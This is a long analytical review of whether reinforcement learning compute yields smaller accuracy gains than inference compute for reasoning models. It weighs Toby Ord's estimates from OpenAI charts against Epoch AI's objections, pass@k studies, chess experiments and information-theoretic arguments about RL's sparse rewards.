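Ord reads both charts as covering an almost exactly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to 80% with more inference. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, and the RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute (four tenfold increases), compared with 100 times more inference compute (two). Ten times more RL compute therefore raises accuracy about as much as 3.2 times (√10) more inference compute.

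Ord thinks this inference slope is common on tests that depend on reasoning. He finds nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on the first version of ARC-AGI. He grants that other combinations of model and test often have flatter curves or level off below 80%. For RL, he also uses a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. It shows accuracy on a different version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grows by four orders of magnitude, the first three for o1 and the last for o3.

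The table converts his readings into slopes. The last two columns give the increase in compute needed to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%, the first assuming the curve is straight in percentage points and the second assuming it is straight in log-odds.

| Curve | Accuracy | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase | 20% to 80%, by points | 20% to 80%, by log-odds |
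|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100x | 30 | 1.39 | 100x | 100x |
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100x | 16.5 | 0.69 | 4,300x | 11,000x |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000x | 15.5 | 0.76 | 7,400x | 4,500x |

RL's slope is 49% to 55% of the inference slope, whichever chart and scale one uses, so it is still about half when scores are converted to log-odds. The curves also cover overlapping ranges of scores on similar tests, which makes the comparison more reliable.

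A small error in the ratio of the slopes causes a much larger error in the factor of 10,000, because the ratio is in the exponent. Suppose each end of both o1 lines is off by 3 points, slightly less than one problem on a 30-problem test. If correcting the errors makes the RL line steeper and the inference line flatter, the RL slope is 72% of the inference slope, and matching 100 times more inference takes about 600 times more RL. If correcting them does the opposite, the RL slope is 41% of the inference slope, and it takes about 77,000 times more RL.

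### Do o3 and GPT-5 fit the pattern?

If ten times more RL raises scores as much as about three times more inference, a model with ten times its predecessor's RL should reach the same scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times o1's RL compute, and Ord measures a gap of about 3x between the two models' curves. This is a more independent check than the o3 training chart, because three of that chart's four orders of magnitude come from o1's training.

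Better data or a better base model would also have reduced the tokens that o3 needed, so the extra RL compute alone may account for less than a factor of 3. Ord describes the chart as plotting performance against tokens, but the o3 announcement from OpenAI (2025) labels its comparison of the two models "Cost vs performance". If the axis is cost, a lower price per token could explain part of the gap between the models.

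Ord again finds a gap of about 3x between o3 and GPT-5, this time on SWE-bench (software repairs) and GPQA Diamond (science questions). This can't test the ratio, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute. Ord writes that the gap "would fit the expected pattern" if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he infers that tenfold increase from the pattern itself. If GPT-5 used only three times as much, the same gap would mean that RL and inference are worth the same per tenfold increase. If it used a hundred times as much, RL would be worth a quarter of what inference is per tenfold increase.

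OpenAI's results in programming contests fit less well. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra RL on coding, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of each problem, and a hand-designed procedure chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, and 362 when allowed to submit 10,000 programs per problem. A version of o3 later wrote about 1,000 candidates for each whole problem. The researchers simply submitted the 50 on which it had used the most compute, and it scored 396, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

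So roughly ten times more RL gave the same gain as more than ten times as many attempts, whereas Ord's rule suggests it would match only three times as many. The comparison is loose, since the paper doesn't give the tokens per attempt and o3 had more recent training data. Making more attempts is also a different use of inference from reasoning for longer. On AIME, voting among o1's attempts and re-ranking them both gave flatter slopes in log-odds than RL did. Ord's "half" therefore applies when RL is compared with longer chains of thought, and RL does better when compared with repeated sampling.

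Ord applies his estimate to other companies as well, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's and he infers that none of them gets notably better returns. But a company that got better returns from RL could still have a model that just matched OpenAI's if it had a weaker base model or used less RL compute.

### What does the training axis count?

OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on the compute axes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version of the essay from November 2025, reproduces a later copy on which OpenAI printed relative compute. The printed numbers confirm that both axes cover a factor of about 100. Relative numbers are enough to calculate a slope, but they don't show what OpenAI counted as training compute.

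The axis can't plausibly include pretraining. A developer finishes pretraining before RL starts, so total training compute could grow a hundredfold during RL only if RL used at least 99 times as much compute as pretraining. Ord estimates that RL used something like 1% as much compute as pretraining for the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) argues similarly about the o3 chart, which OpenAI's presenters showed in a livestream without explaining the axis. The earliest version of o1 on that chart is plotted at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training compute would probably have failed at AIME.

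The choice of axis greatly changes the slope. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. RL compute grows tenfold but the total grows only 9%, so the same gain would look almost vertical on an axis of total training compute.

Epoch AI points out that even if the axis shows only RL compute, nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures it. Many developers fine-tune a model on worked examples of reasoning before RL begins, and it isn't obvious whether the compute for that step should count as RL compute.

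Some of the rise on the o3 chart may also come from inference rather than RL. OpenAI says in its launch post that it pushed both training compute and inference-time reasoning up by another order of magnitude. If the o3 points used ten times as much inference as the o1 points, longer reasoning would account for 1.39 of the 3.04 units of log-odds, based on the inference slope from the o1 chart. The remaining 1.65 units, spread over four orders of magnitude, come to 0.41 per tenfold increase in RL, or 30% of the inference slope instead of 55%.

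The o1 charts could have the same problem, because models tend to write longer chains of thought as RL proceeds, and OpenAI doesn't give the inference setting for its training curve. If reasoning did get longer along that curve, RL at a fixed reasoning length would improve scores less than Ord estimates. The training curve ends at about 66% and the inference curve at about 80%. The finished o1 scored 74.4% at its maximum setting, which matches neither endpoint, so the charts probably show different versions of the model or different test conditions.

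### Could a better RL method close the gap?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a February reply to Ord, calls his observation interesting but says it is hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on unlabelled axes. It also argues that per-use costs matter less than he suggests because inference prices fall quickly. The copy of the chart in Ord's revised paper has the relative numbers, which weakens the objection about labels. The small number of points is a stronger objection, although the o3 chart extends the range to four orders of magnitude and gives almost the same slope.

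Epoch AI's more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, even with accuracy on a linear axis. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small share of training costs, and Epoch AI expects that better methods and more varied training tasks have since steepened the curve.

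Doubling o1's RL slope would raise it to 33 points per tenfold increase, slightly more than the 30 points for inference. The factor of 10,000 would then fall below 100, so an improvement of that size could close the gap. But the improvement may not carry over to the largest models. Khatri and colleagues' runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and outsiders don't know whether o1's method was as inefficient as GRPO.

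An RL curve may also be steep for only a short stretch. With a total gain of 30 points and ScaleRL's fitted B (the parameter that sets how abruptly the S-curve rises), the middle of the curve climbs at a rate of 33 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is about as steep as inference in the o1 chart, but the curve soon flattens. Measurements from different parts of the same run could therefore make RL look better than inference or nearly worthless.

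OpenAI's RL curves are far more gradual. If the same S-curve starts from 0% and has a ceiling of 100%, the o1 and o3 slopes correspond to a B of only about 0.3, far below any of Khatri and colleagues' fits for mathematics. A wider mix of easy and hard problems could stretch the curve. OpenAI may also have added problems or improved its methods as it added compute, especially between o1 and o3. If so, the slope would include their effect, and a developer who ran one recipe for longer on the same problems would gain much less.

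The inference slope isn't fixed either. In the AI Security Institute's tests on hacking challenges, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in inference compute. If better RL steepens both curves, the RL slope could stay near half the inference slope even as both increase.

Despite these objections, Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference often seems more efficient than more RL on tasks a model can solve with more inference. It adds that RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. The gains on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute.

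### Other tests and later curves

The evidence for the RL slope comes almost entirely from AIME, and OpenAI's other results suggest that this is an unusually favourable test. OpenAI attributes o1's improvement over o1-preview, an earlier release, to further RL. On a single attempt, that training added 30 points on AIME but only 4 on GPQA Diamond. The competitive programming paper reports gains of about 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, where o1-preview lacked o1's training with tools, and about 3 on HackerRank Astra, a set of software projects. The ratio between RL and inference would still hold if inference gains shrank by the same proportions on those tests, but OpenAI published no inference curves for them.

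Neither Meta nor Microsoft AI gives a slope for its later RL curves, so the most useful numbers come from Cheng and colleagues. On AIME 2024, they found gains of 13.0 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours with mathematics training alone and 21.9 points with some coding problems added. OpenAI's slope of 16.5 points lies between the two, which makes Ord's reading of the RL chart more credible, though the range is wide.

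Combining curves from different tests can reverse the result. On the harder tasks in the AI Security Institute's study, inference added at most 0.48 units of log-odds per tenfold increase, less than RL added for o1 on AIME. This doesn't refute Ord, because the study used different models and tested them on FrontierMath and TerminalBench rather than AIME. For the same reason, dividing an RL slope from one study by an inference slope from another doesn't give a valid exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

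Ord's estimate is therefore best treated as a measurement of o1 and o3 on competition mathematics, where ten times more RL raised scores about half as much as ten times more reasoning. RL probably was the weaker of the two there, since plausible reading errors don't reverse the order and any unrecorded growth in reasoning length makes RL look better than it was. Applying the same ratio to other tests or newer training methods is a guess. The factor of 10,000 is even less certain, and so is anything that depends on it, such as Ord's estimate that a millionfold increase in RL would match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A developer could measure the ratio directly by saving several versions of a model during one RL run and testing each at several fixed token budgets, preferably on more than one benchmark.

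## Does reinforcement learning add ability, or mainly unlock longer reasoning and steadier answers?

RL usually lengthens a model's chain of thought, so the slope of performance against RL compute includes any gain from the extra inference. To predict how much more RL will improve a model, we need to know how much it helps when the length of the chain of thought is fixed. It also matters whether RL lets the model solve new problems or only makes it solve the same ones more often.

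### Splitting the gain

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate RL's contribution from that of longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model, commonly called Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was its base. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of output tokens. Sonnet 3.6's single score falls slightly below that line. Ord credits RL with the vertical gap between that score and the line, which is the improvement at equal output length. He credits inference with the remaining improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's longest setting.

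| Benchmark | Gain at the older model's length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest grade | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6's answers on MATH, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. A before-and-after comparison on MATH would show a 34-point gain from RL, nearly six times the gain at fixed length.

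Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited RL with about half of the improvement, because Sonnet 3.7 beat its predecessor even with its reasoning mode turned off. But even then, its answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord's correction for length therefore makes a large difference. On MATH, he estimates that scores rise about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, as much as he credits to RL on that test.

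The split also depends on the order of the two steps. Ord applies RL first, at the short length, and then lengthens the reasoning. Suppose we instead gave Sonnet 3.6 thirty times as many tokens and then applied RL. If the extra tokens didn't improve its score before RL, we would attribute all 34 points to RL and none to longer reasoning. If they added 28 points, the order wouldn't matter. Ord has only one length for Sonnet 3.6, so we can't distinguish between these cases from his data.

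Ord accepts that RL teaches the model to use long chains productively, but he is concerned with how much compute the gain requires each time the model is used. After training, 6 of the 34 points require no extra tokens per question, while the other 28 require up to 30 times as many. His split is a sound account of the compute required, but a less convincing account of what caused the improvement, because the 28 points may have needed both the training and the tokens. The s1 experiments do suggest that a model can learn to use longer reasoning without much RL of its own, since fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples was enough.

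Ord's analysis is also limited to one pair of models from one company. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base than Sonnet 3.6, some of the gap at fixed length came from pretraining, and RL's share would be even smaller. A straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%, but when Ord tried S-shaped curves, the gain at fixed length was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

The biggest limitation of Ord's analysis is that it measures the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, while developers now want to know what the next tenfold increase in RL will do. Later models have often needed fewer tokens. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less verbose than Sonnet 3.7's. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Performance at a given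 length therefore improved a lot, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL. Ord says that comparing generations of reasoning models is the more important piece of further work, but that the public data would exaggerate RL's contribution.

### Base models catch up after enough attempts

Even a gain at fixed length could mean either that RL taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it raised the probability of solutions the base model already found occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these by measuring pass@k over many attempts per problem. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

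The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

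RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as a hypothetical benchmark shows. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of the benchmark and a 1% chance in the other half. RL raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%. Pass@1 then rises from 25.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the model now rarely finds solutions to the harder half.

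RL has few chances to reinforce those rare solutions. Yue and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem in their own training runs. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 8 answers will be wrong 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 32 answers per problem, that still happens 72% of the time. Every update for an easier problem also changes the same parameters, and may make the rare solution rarer. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 to 32 answers improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the problems which most need new reasoning are the ones that provide no reward, so training needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, before the model can learn from them.

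The researchers also checked several ways the result could be misleading. The trained models give less varied answers, so the researchers sampled those answers with more randomness to match the base models' variety. This helped a little but didn't close the gap. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

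They went further and claimed that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker, because they tested it on only two problems. On those, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers.

Training the base model on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 raised pass@k at every k tested. This matters for interpreting commercial models because many of the reasoning models people have used combine RL with supervised fine-tuning, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *Tsinghua paper: does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*. A clean test of RL at DeepSeek would compare V3 with R1-Zero, which is weaker than R1.

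### How much of the loss is lost guessing?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right, so when k is a thousand, lucky guesses can raise the score a lot. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) reply to Yue and colleagues that RL promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses, so a fall in pass@k may partly reflect fewer lucky answers.

This objection seems decisive for multiple-choice tests, where a program guessing at random among four choices has a 99% chance of getting a question right at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Luck is a much weaker explanation for programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

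### When both scores rise

Cheng and colleagues, whose RL curves appeared earlier, sampled 1,024 answers per problem from the same Qwen model and from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows the effect of training each model on mathematics. BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, was not part of this training.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
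|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

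Five of the six mathematics results repeat the pattern Yue and colleagues found, all except Qwen on AIME 2025. On BoxNet, however, coverage grew a lot for both models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that whether coverage rises or falls depends on the training data, the test and the base model, and that large gains tend to appear where the base model rarely succeeds.

Each AIME row deserves little weight on its own. For Qwen, each of the two changes in pass@1024 comes from two problems out of 30. Three of those four problems switched between solved and unsolved because of one to three right answers among 1,024 attempts, and random guessing would average one. Neither change is statistically significant in Cheng and colleagues' own test.

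Some changes on single problems are far too large to be luck. After training on mathematics and code, Qwen went from 375 right answers to none on a problem about summing the differences between up to 100,000 numbers. At least one of its earlier programs sorted the numbers first, which makes the sum fast to compute, but all 1,024 later programs ran out of time. Gemma went from 0 right answers to 749 on a BoxNet puzzle in which one box had to make an intermediate move. Because Gemma had no successes in 1,024 attempts before training, its chance of solving the puzzle was probably below 0.29%, so training raised it at least 250-fold.

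Whether that counts as a new ability depends on k, the number of attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle the base model could have produced the solution eventually. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider only numbers of attempts that are practical to run. A rise in the success rate from one in a million to 73% would be a new ability for any practical purpose.

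### New strategies, or old ones chosen more often?

Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen, both before and after mathematics training. They had a language model classify the strategy behind each answer, such as algebraic simplification or a search through all cases. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

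The 12.7% is easy to overread because 16 answers can miss strategies the base model already uses. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. A second batch of base answers would also contain some strategies absent from the first. In one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search. That is a striking change, but the base model could still have been using binary search up to about 17% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance that none of 16 answers would use it.

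Cheng and colleagues' theory explains how RL can raise or lower coverage without adding new strategies. In their simplified model, RL keeps the strategies that worked on similar training problems, drops the rest, and preserves the relative probabilities of those it keeps. Suppose the base model tries method A 70% of the time on a new problem, B 25% and C 5%, and only C works. If B and C worked on similar training problems, RL drops A, which raises C's share to 5/30, or 17%, and pass@16 from 56% to 95%. If A and B worked instead, RL drops C, and no number of attempts will solve the problem. A broader mixture of training problems could therefore change the result of RL as much as more compute does.

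### What happened to individual chess moves

The effect of RL can be studied more directly in chess, because each position has few legal moves and a program can identify the best one. Shen and colleagues estimated how likely small chess models were to play each legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of reasoning per position. They used a model with 50 million parameters for the detailed analysis.

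On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely moves. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 kept rising with RL while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model.

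The team also tested whether RL simply exaggerated existing preferences, which would be equivalent to raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. After 750 steps, the best such transformation accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models' move probabilities, so RL did more than make the choices less random. But this doesn't show that RL created the correct moves, because a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time.

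The models' reasoning changed in a similar way. They considered more and better candidate moves but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves. Shen and colleagues' models are tiny and reason only in chess notation, so the proportions may not carry over to large language models.

### Long tasks blur the distinction

Epoch AI replied to Ord that RL opens up tasks that no amount of inference could have solved before, such as many of METR's. But it conceded part of his argument about length, saying that RL does this largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs and more tool calls. More RL doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into each pass through the network, so the harder tasks still need a lot of inference even after training has made them possible.

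More reliable steps alone could produce this effect. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the model can't repair a mistake. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so it would almost certainly fail at any practical k. If RL raises accuracy to 99%, it succeeds 13% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do well, but the model can now complete a task it effectively couldn't do before.

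Yue and colleagues tested single answers of up to 16,384 tokens in most of their experiments. They suggest that current RL may need repeated interaction with an environment to go beyond the base model, so their results are compatible with Epoch AI's claim. But Epoch AI offers the claim as an observation and doesn't compare the same base model with and without RL on long tasks at large k. Such an experiment would be expensive because each attempt can take hours.

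### What slope to expect from more RL

If most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, the slope against RL compute should stay as steep only while chains of thought keep getting longer. Once a developer limits their length to reduce cost or waiting time, the slope should fall towards the gain at fixed length. Based on Ord's figures, it could fall by well over half, although those figures come from the first move to reasoning models, when chains grew the most.

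If RL mainly makes rare successes frequent, each tenfold increase in RL compute should add less as the easy gains run out, but that slowdown could be a long way off. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and every trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. At 15 points per tenfold increase, closing that gap would take nearly three orders of magnitude more RL compute. Gains would probably slow before then, because some of the base model's successes are lucky guesses that no training can make reliable. More pretraining should raise the limit, and in the chess experiments it also increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

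RL of this kind also replaces some of the benefit of repeated attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' results, one attempt by Qwen after mathematics training scored about as well as four attempts before training on MATH500, both years of AIME and BoxNet, if someone could pick out the right answer among the four. On AIME 2024, training reduced the average gain from ten times as many attempts from 25 points to 17. Adding RL's gains to the base model's gains from repeated attempts would therefore count some of the improvement twice. On BoxNet, however, the gain from ten times as many attempts rose from 10 points to 14, so RL made extra attempts more useful.

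The slope could stay steep on long tasks after it has flattened on short ones, because small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks feasible, as Sinha and colleagues described. A developer who measured RL only on short mathematics problems would then conclude that it had stopped helping when its most useful effects were still growing. Longer tasks would still require more inference compute, so the steeper slope would again combine the effects of RL and inference compute.

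## Does reinforcement learning take in too little information per unit of compute?

Pretraining gives a model the correct token after every prediction, whereas RL usually gives it a single right-or-wrong mark for a whole answer, often more than 10,000 tokens long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that RL therefore provides between a thousand and a million times less information for the same training time. That might explain his estimate that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

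### Counting the bits

Observing an event with probability p gives −log₂(p) bits of information, so less likely events give more. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is Ord's upper limit for each token of pretraining. As the model gets better at predicting text, each token provides less information, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits for most of training.

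In RL, a model that solves a problem with probability p gets −log₂(p) bits from a success and −log₂(1 − p) from a failure. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the entropy of the mark:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds the maximum by differentiating. The derivative, log₂((1 − p) / p), is zero only at p = 0.5, where H is exactly 1. A right-or-wrong mark therefore carries at most one bit on average, and usually less:

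| Pass rate | Bits per answer | Bits per token, for a 10,000-token answer | How many times more pretraining gives, at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 (or 0.9) | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 |
| 0.001 (or 0.999) | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2.6 million |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries 10 bits but happens once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 attempts carry 0.0014 bits each, because failure was almost certain. The reverse holds for a problem that the model almost always solves. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar measure, p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate, to decide which problems get more attempts.

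Reinforcement learning takes in even less information per token on longer tasks. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million output tokens on each of METR's tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Even at a 50% pass rate, training on such tasks would yield about a millionth of a bit per token.

The figure of 3 bits for pretraining is probably too high, though, because most of the remaining loss comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can learn to remove. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, the reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP is about 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits, per token. Ord checks his figure by assuming that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters storing 30 bits each, and dividing that total by about 10¹³ training tokens. But Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce Ord's result to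 0.2 bits per token. The gap for a 10,000-token answer then falls from a factor of 30,000 to about 1,300 by the first estimate or 2,000 by the second, which is still very large.

### Patel's version

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the quantity into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long answers reduce the number of samples per FLOP. Patel adds that RL also gets few bits per sample until the model is already fairly good. Suppose the answer is a single token and an untrained model guesses among 100,000 tokens. Showing it the right token provides 16.6 bits, while telling it whether its guess was right, as RL does, provides 0.00018 bits. The two methods provide equal information at a pass rate of 0.5, and RL provides more above that.

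Patel assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 takes 4.7 such rises, and RL is behind for all of them, so it is behind for most of the compute. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small experiment in which a model has to memorise a random number between 1 and N. In theory, a model shown the number needs a fixed number of examples, while one told only whether each guess is right needs a number of guesses proportional to N. The author reports that 60 training runs matched this prediction.

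RL should therefore depend heavily on the pretrained model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying RL to unfinished versions of a model with a billion parameters. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage failed to improve. RL did need a suitable base. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did.

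### What a bit is worth

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that choosing among eight training runs conveys at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one. Ord accepts that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty web comment seldom does.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), a reply to Ord and Patel, makes this its main argument. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token, and most of those adjustments have little to do with any given task, so they act as noise. RL adjusts the model only towards succeeding at the task. If the number of bits were decisive, training a model to reproduce its own successful answers token by token should beat RL, but the essay reports that this method does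 worse. The essay describes itself as speculative and presents no experiments of its own.

It also explains why RL works on pretrained language models but not from scratch. RL can make changes that need few bits, starting from what the model already does. If a model already uses the right method 1% of the time, singling out that method takes about 7 bits, and the same change may help with thousands of other problems. Learning a language requires far too many separate facts for RL to teach it this way.

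### How small a change RL makes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains only a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the width of the thin matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters of rank 1 matched training all the parameters in RL on mathematics. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

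The researchers had expected this from counting bits, since the grade on each answer carries at most one. One RL run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its grades carried at most 320,000 bits, while even the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. R1-Zero improved fivefold on AIME with grades on 5.3 million answers, which carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

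In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of a Qwen model with 7 billion, which raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same number of parameters reached 83%. They argue that rewards help the model pick out the features that matter, because over many attempts those features keep occurring with high rewards while the rest average out. A worked solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so the model has to absorb all of them.

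This supports the claim that RL conveys little information, but it weakens the argument that RL therefore gives poor returns. The run graded about 90,000 answers, which could supply at most 90,000 bits, and the resulting change to the model could hold only 208 bits. Even if the grades supplied far less than their maximum, the total amount of information probably did not limit the result. Noise in the updates may have mattered more.

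The result may not apply widely. On harder mathematics tests, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the average gain from full training in the same model, but only 29% in a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suspect that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change their style, for example by writing longer answers.

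Other adapter experiments gave less consistent results. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), some small models learned better with rank 256 than with lower ranks, while others became unstable. Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that ordinary LoRA failed abruptly as its rank increased, while two adapters with a different structure stayed stable. The number of parameters therefore can't fully explain these results.

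*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used just 100 problems to train a rank-32 adapter to imitate the token probabilities of a model that had been through RL. The adapter matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics tests. RL may therefore use most of its compute to find a change that is quite simple to describe.

### Getting more from each answer

Comparing a group of answers to the same problem helps by removing the effect of the problem's difficulty from each reward, but it doesn't increase the information per answer. A group of k answers carries at most k × H(p) bits, or H(p) per answer.

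Giving partial credit can increase the information in each score. A score with B levels carries at most log₂(B) bits, so scoring a program by how many of nine tests it passes gives ten levels and at most 3.3 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way.

Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps, but the scoring takes compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared several reward systems at roughly equal compute on a model with 3 billion parameters. The best runs scored 70.8% with a plain right-or-wrong reward, 70.2% with partial credit, and 71.4% with a separate model that judged the steps. The step-by-step judge beat the plain reward by three questions out of 500. The study used only two answers per problem and few repeated runs, so its results don't rule out a benefit in other settings.

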